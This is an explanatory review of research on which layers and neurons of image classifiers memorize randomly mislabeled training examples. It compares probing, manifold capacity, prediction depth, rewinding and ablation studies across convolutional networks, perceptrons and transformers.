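# Which Layers and Neurons Memorize Mislabeled Training Examples

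## What it means to ask where a wrong label is memorized

A neural network that classifies images learns from pictures labeled with their class. Real-world datasets contain some wrong labels, and a network trained for long enough learns to reproduce those along with the right ones. Researchers have reached seemingly incompatible conclusions about where in the network this memorization happens. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, concluded that it takes place mostly in the deeper layers, near the output. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, found it in a small set of neurons scattered over many layers. Both groups trained image classifiers on partly random labels, but they measured different things, which explains much of the disagreement.

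A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple function to each sum and outputs the results as a new list. The multipliers in those sums are called weights. Each entry in the new list is the activation of one neuron, and the whole list is the layer's representation of the network's input. In convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, a layer slides small filters across the picture, and Maini and colleagues count everything one filter produces (a channel) as a single neuron.

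Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, used a multilayer perceptron, a very plain kind of network. It takes an image of a handwritten digit as 784 pixel values, turns these into 512 numbers, then into another 512, then into ten, one for each digit. Its answer is the digit with the largest number.

Training starts from random weights. The network processes a batch of examples, and a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the labels. The training algorithm then computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and shifts every weight a little to lower the loss. One pass over the training set is an epoch, and a copy of the weights saved at some epoch is a checkpoint.

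Asking where a wrong label is memorized can mean asking about the trained weights, which are the same for every input, or about the representations, each of which is computed for one input at one layer. The two questions can have different answers.

### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing all the labels with random ones. They did not adjust any training settings. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels but only chance accuracy, 9.78%, on test images. With the true labels, the same network reached 100% on the training set and 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception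 model fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses the networks' ability to fit random labels to argue against the idea that networks generalize well because they can only express simple rules.

Zhang and colleagues constructed a two-layer network with 2n + k parameters that can reproduce any labeling of n examples with k input numbers each. They also described a deeper version in which each of the L layers needs only on the order of n/L parameters. Random labels can therefore be stored in one wide layer or spread across many narrow ones. Where they end up depends on training, because the task itself doesn't require a particular location.

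Most studies of where wrong labels are memorized randomize only some of the labels, so that one network learns both correct and incorrect labels. Maini and colleagues usually gave 10% of the training examples a randomly chosen incorrect label. Stephenson and colleagues shuffled labels among a chosen fraction of the examples and trained until training accuracy passed 99% or they reached 1,000 epochs. The two methods differ slightly because shuffling sometimes gives an example its correct label. When labels are drawn uniformly from ten classes, about one in ten of the random labels is correct.

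A fitted random label counts as memorized, rather than learned in the ordinary way, because the experimenter picked it without looking at the image, so no general pattern connects the two. Other images of the same class mostly carry the right label and push the network toward it. To output the wrong label, the network has to respond to something that distinguishes this image from the rest of its class, which Stephenson and colleagues call "spurious signals in the input".

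Baygorrea and Gomes measured how much a network's predictions depend on the noisy labels once the true class is known, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). After 200 epochs, the value was between 0.86 and 0.94 on the training images. It was between 0.014 and 0.031 on test images, for which they drew fresh wrong labels by the same procedure. They attributed these small test values to the bias of estimating such a quantity from a finite sample, so what the network had learned about the wrong labels applied only to the training images.

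The argument depends on the noise being random. Baygorrea and Gomes also tried pair-flip noise, which always replaces a digit with the next one up. At a noise rate of 40%, the network already output the "wrong" label for 21% of the mislabeled images after one epoch, and nearly all of that came from a general tendency to answer one digit too high, regardless of which images had changed labels. A similar problem arises when every training label is changed to an incorrect class. Each label then shows that the image does not belong to that class, and the network learns this. Test accuracy dropped to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Neither problem is serious when a moderate share of labels is changed at random. At noise rates up to 80%, a network would match the wrong labels by accident in at most about 2% of cases after one epoch.

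Memorization, then, means here that the trained network outputs the wrong label that came with a mislabeled example. Other definitions are in use, and Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, found no widely adopted one in their survey. The main rival is the leave-one-out definition, which they trace to Vitaly Feldman. It scores an example x with label y as

mem(x, y) = Pr[f(x) = y, training with the example] − Pr[f(x) = y, training without it],

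where f is the trained network and the probabilities run over the randomness of training. Computing this directly is expensive, since it takes repeated training with and without each example. For mislabeled examples the two definitions nearly coincide. In the runs with 40% noise, Baygorrea and Gomes's finished networks misclassified about 34% of test images. If those errors spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, an image left out of training would get one particular wrong label about 4% of the time, against 98% for the mislabeled images in the training set, which puts the leave-one-out score near 0.94. The definitions part ways over unusual images with correct labels. A network may get such an image right only because it trained on it, and the leave-one-out score counts that as memorization too.

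### True class first, wrong label later

Networks learn correct labels faster than wrong ones. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels and tracked accuracy on held-out validation images. Accuracy peaked well before the network had fitted the training set, then declined as the network fitted the wrong labels. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) calls the period before the peak early learning and reports that during this period the network predicts the true class even for many mislabeled images. Stephenson and colleagues saw the same in larger convolutional networks.

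Baygorrea and Gomes trained their perceptron on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, after changing 40% of the labels to a wrong digit. At epoch 5 the network output the true digit for 95.7% of the mislabeled images and the wrong label for at most 3%. It had memorized 10% of the wrong labels by epoch 12, 50% by epoch 20, 90% by about epoch 45 and 98% by epoch 200. Accuracy on test images peaked at 96.5% around epoch 5 and ended at 65.9%. These figures are averages over ten runs with Adam, a common training algorithm. None of the Adam runs with wrong labels reached 99.9% accuracy on the training labels, but runs using plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum did, typically after 113 to 122 epochs. The epoch counts are specific to this small network and dataset, but the same order of events has been found much more widely.

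Stephenson and colleagues' explanation is that correctly labeled images of a class share features, so early in training their contributions to the gradient point the same way and add up. Images that share a random label have only the label in common, so their contributions largely cancel.

This order helps experimenters locate memorization. A network that now answers "dog" for a mislabeled cat very probably answered "cat" at some earlier checkpoint, so they can compare the two versions layer by layer, or even mix layers from both. The order also suggests that memorization acts as an override, in which later training adds something that changes the answer for one image the network could already recognize as a cat.

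### Four questions

"Where" can now mean at least four things, each with its own experimental procedure.

- At which layer can one read the wrong label? The experimenter collects a layer's representations of the training images and checks whether a mislabeled image lies closest to images of its true class or to images of the class on its label. Prediction depth, the earliest layer from which such nearest-neighbor readings all agree with the final output, turns this into one number per image.
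- Which layer's weights, if put back, lose it? Rewinding returns one layer to an earlier checkpoint and leaves the others as trained. If the wrong label vanishes, the output depended on something the layer had learned since then.
- Which layers could the network relearn without the wrong label? The experimenter resets a layer, freezes all the others and trains it again on clean examples alone. If the wrong label comes back, the other layers must already have held what was needed to produce it.
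- Which neurons carry it? Ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero. If the answer for one mislabeled image flips while the answers for other images stay put, that neuron was doing something specific to the image.

Reading a label from part of a network leaves the network unchanged and tests only whether the label can be detected there. Rewinding, retraining and ablation test whether that part affects the output, because they change the network and measure the result.

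### A toy network

A toy network with hand-picked weights shows how far the answers can differ. Its input is a pair (t, d), where t is the true class, +1 or −1, and d is 1 for a single mislabeled example and 0 for everything else. So d represents the spurious signal that singles out one image. Layer 1 computes h = (h1, h2) = (t, 0.1d). Layer 2 computes the output h1 − 20·h2, and its sign is the predicted class. The mislabeled example belongs to class +1 but is labeled −1.

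| Example | Input (t, d) | Layer 1: (h1, h2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, class +1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Clean, class −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Mislabeled, true class +1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0.1) | 1 − 2 = −1 |

Reading the label from an example's nearest neighbors places memorization in layer 2. After layer 1, the mislabeled example is 0.1 away from the clean examples of its true class and about 2 away from the others, so its nearest neighbors are all labeled +1. It coincides with the class −1 examples only at the output. But the result depends on the method of reading. Layer 2 is just a weighted sum of h1 and h2, and a linear probe (a classifier that computes such a sum) could find the same weights if its training data included the mislabeled example. That probe would read the wrong label from layer 1. A linear probe could even read it from the raw input, as t − 2d.

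Rewinding shows that layer 1 is just as necessary as layer 2 for producing the wrong label, although the nearest neighbors at layer 1 did not reveal that label. Suppose that before memorization layer 1 kept h2 near 0 and layer 2 multiplied h2 by something near 0, so both layers gave d almost no weight. If we restore only layer 1 to that state, the mislabeled example comes out of it as roughly (1, 0), and the output is about 1, the true class. If we restore only layer 2, h2 is still 0.1, but layer 2 multiplies it by nearly 0, and the output is again about 1. Restoring either layer is enough because d affects the output only by passing through both.

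Neither layer can recover the wrong label by training on clean examples, because d is 0 on all of them. The weight that connects d to h2 is therefore multiplied by zero, so its gradient is zero and training never changes it. The weight on h2 in layer 2 doesn't change for the same reason.

Suppose we add a redundant third layer to the network that multiplies the output by a number c, which training sets to 1. Resetting c to its starting value of 0 erases the memorized label along with every correct answer. Retraining c on only clean examples returns it to 1, and the network again outputs −1 for the mislabeled example. So if resetting a layer to its starting point erases a wrong label, that is weak evidence that the layer stored anything about that label.

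Setting neuron h2 to zero makes the network output 1, the true class, for the mislabeled example and doesn't change its output for any clean example. Setting h1 to zero makes it output −2 for the mislabeled example, which is still the wrong label, and 0 for both clean classes. So h2 alone carries the memorized label, and it is in layer 1, one layer before the nearest neighbors first showed the wrong label.

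Unlike the toy network, a real network has no input coordinate that marks an image as mislabeled, so it has to compute its own d from the pixels. Wrong labels also have to share neurons. Baygorrea and Gomes's perceptron has 1,024 hidden neurons, and at 40% noise it memorized about 23,500 wrong labels. Finally, the toy network's override leaves every other example unchanged, but the perceptron's test accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points while it memorized, so whatever a trained network uses in place of d also responds to images it has never seen.

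## At which layer the wrong label can be read from the representations

In the toy network, a linear probe could read the wrong label from the raw input, but the label did not appear among the nearest neighbors until the output. In real networks too, a probe's reading at some layer is evidence of memorization only if we know what the probe would have found there without memorization.

### How a probe works

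To probe a layer, an experimenter runs images through the trained network, saves the layer's activation vector for each image, and fits a simple classifier to those vectors. The experimenter chooses whether to fit the given labels or the true ones, and which images to test the classifier on.

A linear probe, which classifies by weighted sums of a layer's activations, can usually fit any labels when the layer has at least as many activations as there are training images. Stephenson and colleagues trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes. The first layer outputs 64 channels of 32 × 32 activations, or 65,536 per image, so a linear probe on all 65,536 could probably fit a random labeling of the whole training set even before the network was trained. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Ketha and Ramaswamy,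 2025) quotes a warning from Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who used linear probes to study intermediate layers, that probe measurements on networks fitted to random labels would be "entirely meaningless".

That claim is too strong, because an experimenter can fit the probe without some of the mislabeled training images and then test it on them. Their wrong labels are random, so the probe can predict them better than chance only if the network has already moved each image's representation toward those of other images with the same given label.

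Nearest-neighbor probes test for this kind of grouping more directly. They give an image the most common label among the k training images with the closest activation vectors. If k is 1 and each training image counts as its own neighbor, the probe reproduces every training label, even from raw pixels. *DNN or k-NN* (Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro, 2018) used k = 30, so an image's own label supplies at most one of the thirty votes, and a wrong label will generally win only if many of the image's neighbors have that label.

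Ketha and Ramaswamy built a geometric probe that fits each class with a subspace through the origin, capturing 99% of the variance in that class's activation vectors. The probe assigns an image to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the image's own vector. On test images, its accuracy was broadly similar to that of five standard probes, including linear and nearest-neighbor probes, although the best probe varied by layer and network. Its results on training images need more caution because each subspace passes close to most of the images used to fit it, so the probe may return their given labels whether or not the network has grouped them that way.

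### Classes as clouds of points

Stephenson and colleagues treated the activation vectors of all images in a class as a cloud of points, which they call a manifold, and measured how easily flat boundaries can separate the clouds. This measure does not depend on fitting one probe to one set of labels.

In a layer with N dimensions, P clouds can be divided into a plus group and a minus group in 2^P ways. A split works if a flat boundary can separate the two groups. As the number of dimensions per cloud falls, the share of splits that work drops from nearly all to almost none. The capacity, α = P/N, is the ratio at which about half of the splits work. A high capacity means that the classes remain separable even when they have few dimensions to share.

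The chance level of capacity is its value when the M points in each cloud are unrelated to one another. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a flat boundary in N dimensions can make about half of all possible splits of 2N scattered points. The P clouds contain PM points, so they reach this level when PM = 2N, which gives α = P/N = 2/M. Stephenson and colleagues used 100 classes with M = 50 images each, so their chance level was 0.04, which corresponds to separating 5,000 unrelated points in 2,500 dimensions. If every cloud shrank to a single point, the same theorem would give a capacity of 2.

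The theory that they borrowed from statistical physics explains capacity by the shape and arrangement of the clouds. For any one split, the position of the boundary depends on a few points at the edges of the clouds, and the theory condenses these into one "anchor point" s per cloud. Three quantities follow from averaging over many splits:

- The radius R measures how far the anchor points lie from the middle of their cloud, with R² the average of ‖s‖².
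- The dimension D measures how many directions the anchor points spread over. It is the average of (t·s/‖s‖)², where t is a random vector standing in for the influence of the other clouds.
- The center correlation ρ is the average absolute correlation between the centers of two clouds.

When the centers point in random directions, the capacity is close to that of balls with radius R and dimension D:

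1/α = ∫ φ(t) · (R√D − t)² / (R² + 1) dt, for t from −∞ to R√D,

where t is now a single number and φ is the standard normal density. Setting R to 0 makes the integral ½ and recovers the capacity of 2 for single points. Larger or higher-dimensional clouds have lower capacity, and so do clouds whose centers are correlated. The theory's predictions matched capacities that Stephenson and colleagues found by direct search in their own networks.

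They applied the measure to four sets of images:

- Unpermuted: training images that kept their labels, grouped by label.
- Permuted: training images with shuffled labels, grouped by the shuffled label.
- Restored: the same images as in the permuted set, grouped by their true class.
- Test: images held out of training, grouped by their true class.

The permuted and restored sets contain the same activation vectors, so any difference in capacity between them comes from whether the layer arranges the images by given label or by what they show.

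### The late layers regroup the mislabeled images

Stephenson and colleagues shuffled half the labels, trained VGG-16 from ten random starting points, and measured each layer at the epoch with the best test accuracy and at the end of training.

At the best epoch, the capacity of the restored set rose with depth while its radius and dimension shrank, and the restored set did not differ significantly from the test set. The capacity of the permuted set stayed near 0.04 at every layer. Every layer still arranged the mislabeled images by their true class, even though the network had been trained on the shuffled labels.

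By the end of training, the early layers had barely changed. From the twelfth of the 13 convolutional layers onward, the capacity of the permuted set rose abruptly, its radius and dimension fell, and the capacity of the restored set dropped below its value at the best epoch. In these last layers, the network had separated images of the same class and grouped images that shared only a random label. The permuted set contains no correctly labeled images, apart from the few that drew their own class by chance, so these capacities don't show whether an apple labeled "chair" ends up near real chairs or only near other images mislabeled "chair".

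Other convolutional networks behaved similarly. In ResNet-18, the permuted set stayed at chance until the last two layers measured. AlexNet, which is shallower, showed a weaker rise over its last three layers and took many more epochs to memorize the labels. ResNet-18 showed the same pattern on Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes, although it had memorized only some of the wrong labels after 1,000 epochs. Changing the share of shuffled labels on CIFAR-100 made little difference, and the permuted set remained near chance in the first and middle layers of all three architectures.

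Shuffled labels can start to become separable before the last few layers. Stephenson and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron with five hidden layers on artificial data, in which each class was a sphere of random points that overlapped the others. The shuffled labels became increasingly separable after the second hidden layer, less than halfway through the network. Both the data and the architecture differed from those in the other experiments, so this result doesn't show which of them made the regrouping start earlier.

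### How much of the true class remains

Capacity treats the two groupings separately. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu, in *Are all layers created equal* (2025), compared them in a single number. Their starting point was neural collapse, the tendency of networks late in training to squeeze the last-layer vectors of each class toward one point and to spread those points evenly apart. To follow the squeezing from layer to layer, they calculated for every pair of classes

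(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²),

where μ is the average vector of a class and σ² the average squared distance of its images from that vector. They summed the result over all pairs. A low total means tight classes that lie far apart. The total for the clean labels divided by the total for the noisy labels is what Zhou and colleagues call the memorization ratio. Above 1, the layer groups images more tightly by the noisy labels than by the clean ones.

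With two equally large classes and the same noise rate in each, the two totals are equal, and the ratio is 1, when the mislabeled images of both classes have moved halfway from their true class toward their labeled class. So the ratio passes 1 at about the point where mislabeled images become closer to their labeled class than to their true class.

Zhou and colleagues trained ResNets with 18, 50 and 152 layers on CIFAR-10 after shuffling various shares of the labels. In all three, the ratio increased with layer depth and passed 1 in the final layers, and it reached higher values in the deeper networks. They found similar trends on CIFAR-10N, which relabels CIFAR-10 with human annotations, at noise rates of about 9%, 17% and 40%. Human annotation errors are not purely random, since people confuse some classes more than others, so the similar trends suggest that the late regrouping isn't peculiar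 to artificial noise.

Swin Transformers, image networks that use attention to relate patches of a picture, gave a different result. Their ratio stayed below 1 in every layer and fell as the networks got deeper. Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that these networks memorize less. They may be right, but the paper does not report how many of the wrong labels each network had learned to output. The ratio would be low in a network that never fitted the wrong labels, but it could also be low in one that fitted them as the toy network did, with a small displacement in each vector and a final weighted sum sensitive to it. The ResNets and the Transformers were also trained differently, so architecture is not the only possible explanation.

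Ketha and Ramaswamy looked for the true class inside networks that had already fitted noisy labels. They trained a perceptron on MNIST after giving 40% of the training images a random label, which changes about 36% of the labels. A geometric probe fitted to the same noisy labels and applied to the middle layer assigned over 90% of the training images to their true class. Only 64% of the images had correct labels, so the probe must have assigned at least 72% of the mislabeled images to their true class (26 of the remaining 36 percentage points). On a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the probe reached about 85% in one layer, so by the same arithmetic it assigned at least 58% of the mislabeled images to their true class.

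The networks' hidden layers separated the classes of new images better than their outputs did. When Ketha and Ramaswamy randomized 80% of the MNIST labels, the perceptron classified only 34% of test images correctly, but the probe, again fitted only to the noisy labels, passed 80% on the later layers. When they randomized all the labels and then fitted the probe to the true ones, it still reached 95% on test images at the last hidden layer. Handwritten digits are fairly easy to tell apart from their raw pixels, so the network may simply have preserved information already in the input. On CIFAR-100, where the classes are much harder to distinguish, the corresponding result for AlexNet was 4%, against 1% for guessing.

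A late layer can therefore group the training images by their given labels and still place many new images near their true class. Much of the drop in test accuracy that comes with memorization seems to be due to how the output layer uses the final representations, and less of it to damage in the representations themselves.

### Networks trained only on random labels

Some earlier studies compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on entirely random labels, which can be learned only by memorizing individual images. Cohen and colleagues did this in 2018 with Wide-ResNet 28-10, a ResNet with unusually many channels, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They fitted a nearest-neighbor probe and two linear probes, logistic regression and a support vector machine, to the layers. Probe accuracy improved gradually with depth in the networks trained on true labels, but in those trained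 on random labels, the probes recovered the training labels only in the last layers. All three probes showed this pattern, so the late onset was not just a product of the nearest-neighbor method.

Cohen and colleagues also compared each network's output with the prediction of a nearest-neighbor probe on the second-to-last layer over the course of training. Under random labels, the two matched about equally well on training and test images until the network reached 100% training accuracy. After that, they matched almost perfectly on training images, but the match got worse on test images. The network had grouped its training images by their random labels, and new images did not fit into those groups.

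Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, asked instead whether networks that memorize the same labels end up alike. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels and five with one fixed set of random labels, all from different starting weights. To compare a layer in two networks, they looked for a weighted sum of the first network's neurons and a weighted sum of the second's that rise and fall together as closely as possible over the images. Repeating the search gives a series of such pairs, each uncorrelated with the ones before. The distance between the layers is

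d = 1 − Σ αᵢρᵢ,

where ρᵢ is the correlation of the i-th pair and αᵢ is the share of the first layer's activity that the pair accounts for.

In the early layers, the memorizing networks were as similar to one another as the networks trained on true labels were. In the later layers they diverged much more, and two networks that had memorized the same labels were no more alike than a memorizing network and one trained on the true labels. At the output, all five memorizing networks agreed on the training images but disagreed on test images. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) describes a similar finding as one way to learn and "N ways to memorize".

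Such comparisons have a limit much like that of linear probes. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) showed that a measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations cannot find meaningful similarity between layers with more dimensions than there are data points. The correlation method of Morcos and colleagues is such a measure, but they reduced the problem by averaging each channel over the whole image, which leaves one number per channel.

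More fundamentally, disagreement between networks is only indirect evidence of where memorized labels first appear. Late layers may differ because the labels first appear there, or because networks can arrange images by a random label in many equally good ways, and the differences add up with depth. Even the networks trained on true labels differed considerably in their later layers. The study's results are consistent with the regrouping in late layers that Stephenson and colleagues measured inside single networks, but would not have established it on their own.

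### Unusual images with correct labels

*Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks* (2023) appears to contradict all this, concluding that memorization "is not fixed to some specific parts of the network". Jamroż and Kurdziel used the leave-one-out definition and did not change the datasets' labels. They selected the images with memorization scores above 0.9 from CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, along with similar numbers of the least memorized images and of randomly chosen images. They estimated the scores for ResNet-18 by training 2,000 copies of the network.

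ResNets consist of four stages, and Jamroż and Kurdziel examined the representations at the end of each. For each of the three selections of images, they fitted a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to each class and measured how much the distributions of different classes diverged. The classes separated mainly between the second and third stages. Memorized images separated by class in almost the same way as typical ones and ended up only slightly less distinct.

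Most of these images had correct labels, so they lacked the conflict between given label and true class that the other experiments measure. The features that separate chairs from apples help the network fit both ordinary chairs and an odd-looking chair labeled "chair", and it has no earlier prediction to override. The analysis also compared memorized images of one class with memorized images of another, so it could not show at which stage the network groups odd chairs with ordinary ones. The result is weak evidence against the findings about mislabeled images, but it is a good reason not to extend them to everything that counts as memorized under the leave-one-out definition.

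### Grouping and its cause

There is fairly strong evidence that, in convolutional networks trained on photographs, mislabeled images stay grouped with their true class through most of the layers and regroup by given label near the end. Capacity, within-class spread and ordinary probes all support this. But the layer where the images regroup may not be the one whose weights cause it, because a layer's activations also depend on the weights of the layers before it. For example, the activations at the twelfth convolutional layer of VGG-16 depend on the weights of all twelve layers.

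Earlier layers might have learned to shift each mislabeled image slightly, by too little to change the capacity, so that a later layer could amplify the shift. The two layers of the toy network worked this way. Or the earlier layers might have learned nothing about the mislabeled images, and the later ones might have picked out details that almost any set of early filters would pass on. The capacity curves could look the same in both cases. The stable geometry of the early layers also doesn't mean that their weights stopped changing, because many changes to the weights leave the arrangement of the classes intact. To distinguish these possibilities, one has to alter the weights and observe the output, as Stephenson and colleagues did when they reset individual layers to earlier epochs.

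## Prediction depth: the layer at which the output is settled

Prediction depth is measured for each image, so it can be used to find the layer at which a network groups a particular frog mislabeled "truck" with the trucks. Manifold capacity can't be used this way because it describes whole classes. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) introduced prediction depth to measure how hard an image is for a network, on the idea that an easy image needs only a few layers.

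They put nearest-neighbor probes at the input, after a series of layers, and after the softmax, the final step that turns class scores into probabilities. Like Cohen and colleagues, they used 30 neighbors for each vote. If pₗ(x) is the label that probe l returns for image x, and f(x) is the network's final answer, then

depth(x) = the smallest l such that pₘ(x) = f(x) for every m ≥ l.

Suppose a small network has five probes, numbered from 0 at the input to 4 at the softmax.

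| Image | Labels from probes 0 to 4 | Network's answer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog labeled "truck" | frog, frog, frog, truck, truck | truck | 3 |
| Frog labeled "frog" | frog, frog, frog, frog, frog | frog | 0 |
| Blurred frog labeled "truck" | cat, deer, ship, truck, truck | truck | 3 |

The two mislabeled frogs have the same prediction depth, although the early layers grouped only one of them with other frogs. A high depth therefore shows that the earlier probes had not yet settled on the final answer, but it does not show which classes they predicted instead.

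The definition uses the network's answer rather than the correct one, so it also applies to images the network has never seen. Depth is measured in probes, and the number of probes differs between architectures, so Baldock and colleagues rescaled depths to run from 0 to 1 when comparing architectures.

Prediction depth is measured with nearest neighbors rather than a linear probe because a linear probe can give almost every training image a very low depth. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, logistic regression could separate the whole training set by class after the first convolution.

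### Difficulty and time

Baldock and colleagues trained ResNet-18, VGG-16 and a multilayer perceptron with seven hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For each combination of architecture and dataset, they trained 250 networks on random selections of 90% of the training images and 25 on all of them, or 3,300 networks in total.

In ResNet-18, the average depth was lowest for Fashion-MNIST, followed by SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is roughly how a person would rank their difficulty. Images with a high depth in one network tended to have a high depth in others trained from different random seeds. Depths also agreed across architectures, more closely between the two convolutional networks than between VGG-16 and the perceptron. Networks trained on different selections of images mostly gave the same answer for held-out images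 with a low depth, but often gave different answers for those with a high depth.

Baldock and colleagues also found that images learned later in training had higher prediction depths on average, in all three architectures and on all four datasets. They counted an image as learned at the training step after which the network's answer for it no longer changed. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports the same positive correlation in language models, on every task it examined. The paper measures depth with a trained probe that turns each layer's activations into a prediction of the next word, instead of a nearest-neighbor vote.

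Since networks learn wrong labels late, the correlation suggests that mislabeled images should have high prediction depths. Baldock and colleagues tested this by randomizing 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels and training VGG-16 from five random seeds. They plotted the network's accuracy during training, and the accuracy of the probes at each layer of the trained network, from input to output.

The two sets looked much alike. As usual, the network learned the original classes first and the random labels later. In the finished network, probes at earlier layers predicted the original classes, and probes at later layers predicted the random labels.

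The second set of curves resembles the first, but this doesn't establish that early layers preserve what the network learned early in training, and late layers what it learned late. As with manifold capacity, an early layer may have changed during memorization, but too little to alter the votes.

### The same image held out and trained on

Baldock and colleagues trained each of the 250 networks without a random tenth of the images, so they could compare an image's average prediction depth in networks that had trained on it with its average in networks that had not. These two averages differ sharply for mislabeled images.

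A network that has not trained on the frog labeled "truck" places the picture among frogs at every layer and predicts "frog", so the prediction depth is low. A network that has trained on it predicts "truck", but its early probes still return "frog", so the depth is high. The depth would be higher in the second network even if the early layers treated the picture identically in both, because the early probes' results are compared with a different final prediction.

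Correctly labeled images can show the same pattern. Baldock and colleagues found that ResNet-18 confuses birds photographed in flight against a blue sky with airplanes. Such a bird has a low depth when held out, because the network confidently classifies it as an airplane, and a high depth when the network has had to learn that it is a bird. Low held-out depth combined with high training depth therefore identifies images whose label conflicts with their appearance, whether or not the label is wrong.

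### From late settling to late storage

*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* states that "early layers generalize while later layers memorize", but Baldock and colleagues list this among phenomena already known from the literature and cite Stephenson for it. Later papers often credit them with the conclusion. Maini and colleagues do so when describing the view they set out to test. *FairDropout* (2025) credits Baldock and Stephenson jointly with the observation that memorization occurs mainly in later layers, and a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), attributes a similar claim about deeper layers to Baldock. Baldock and colleagues' own contribution is the finding that predictions that settle in early layers are more consistent across networks, appear earlier in training and have wider margins. These findings don't show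 which weights hold a memorized label.

To get from prediction depth to a claim about weights, one needs an argument with three premises:

1. The nearest-neighbor votes settle on a wrong label only in the late layers.
2. If the votes settle on a label late, the network computes that label late.
3. If the network computes a label late, the late layers' weights store it.

Wei and colleagues report evidence against the idea that the last layers memorize the training examples, though they call it "a reasonable inference". The inference is reasonable as a first guess, but only the first of these premises has much support.

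### Do the votes settle late?

In the networks that Baldock and colleagues studied, the outputs for mislabeled examples settle in later layers, but a vote among 30 neighbors could hardly have produced any other result.

If the random labels in the run with 40% randomized labels came evenly from all ten classes, 64% of the frog images carry the label "frog" (60% kept it and 4% drew it by chance), and 4% carry each of the other nine labels. If the mislabeled frog's 30 nearest neighbors in a layer are all frogs, about 19 of them are labeled "frog" and about one is labeled "truck". Even with this much noise, "truck" has almost no chance of winning the vote until the layer has moved the image away from the other frogs and into a neighborhood where "truck" is the most common label.

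Prediction depth marks the layer at which the network regroups a mislabeled image. This is useful to know for a single image, but it largely repeats what Stephenson and colleagues found with manifold capacity. The two results agree because both measure grouping, so they should not count as independent evidence about where the network stores the memorized label.

Baldock and colleagues also tested other numbers of neighbors. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the probes' accuracy was nearly the same with 3, 10 or 30. This addresses the concern that 30 was an arbitrary choice, but not the objection about isolated wrong labels, because even with three neighbors, the majority label around a mislabeled frog will usually be "frog".

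### Late settling without wrong labels

Clean images often have high depth too, so high depth is not a reliable sign of a memorized wrong label. *Sample Selection via Contrastive Fragmentation for Noisy Label Regression* (2025) measured average depths in ResNet-18 networks that sorted photographs of faces into age groups. It used 30 neighbors, as Baldock and colleagues had, and trained each network to more than 99% accuracy on its training labels.

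| Task | Average depth, no added noise | Average depth, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|
| All four age groups | 6.63 | 7.25 |
| First and third groups only | 3.78 | 4.81 |
| Second and fourth groups only | 3.70 | 4.79 |

Adding noise raised the average depth in every task, but the choice of task had a larger effect. The four-group network without added noise settled later than either two-group network with it. In the four-group task, the most common depth was nine, the last hidden level measured, so the depth of many images could increase little when noise was added. The paper treats a low average depth as a sign that fewer examples require memorization. Its results are equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that neighboring age groups are hard to tell apart.

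Baldock and colleagues deliberately made predictions settle later by changing how they trained the network. They had noticed that images with a high prediction depth tend to have a small output margin, the gap between the highest class score and the next highest. On CIFAR-10 test images in VGG-16, the correlation between prediction depth and the logarithm of the margin was −0.70. To test whether smaller margins would come with later settling, they needed a training method that does not push margins up.

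Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, keeps falling as a network becomes more confident in an answer that is already correct. A zero-margin hinge loss adds up the amounts by which other classes outscore the labeled class, so it drops to zero as soon as the labeled class has the highest score. Baldock and colleagues combined this loss with very small training steps, each computed from the whole training set, because the noise in ordinary small-batch training also tends to widen margins. Full-set steps take a lot of compute, so the team used only 4,096 CIFAR-10 images, half horses and half deer. They tried all four combinations of loss and training method.

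| Loss | Training steps computed from | Accuracy | Average output margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Small batches | 87.6% | 16 |
| Cross-entropy | Whole training set | 86.7% | 11 |
| Zero-margin hinge | Small batches | 83.9% | 0.06 |
| Zero-margin hinge | Whole training set | 69.5% | 0.0002 |

Only the combination of hinge loss and full-batch training made the network wait until its very last layers to group the training images by class. In earlier layers, the probes did only slightly better than in an untrained network. The training images had their original labels, so late settling does not require wrong labels.

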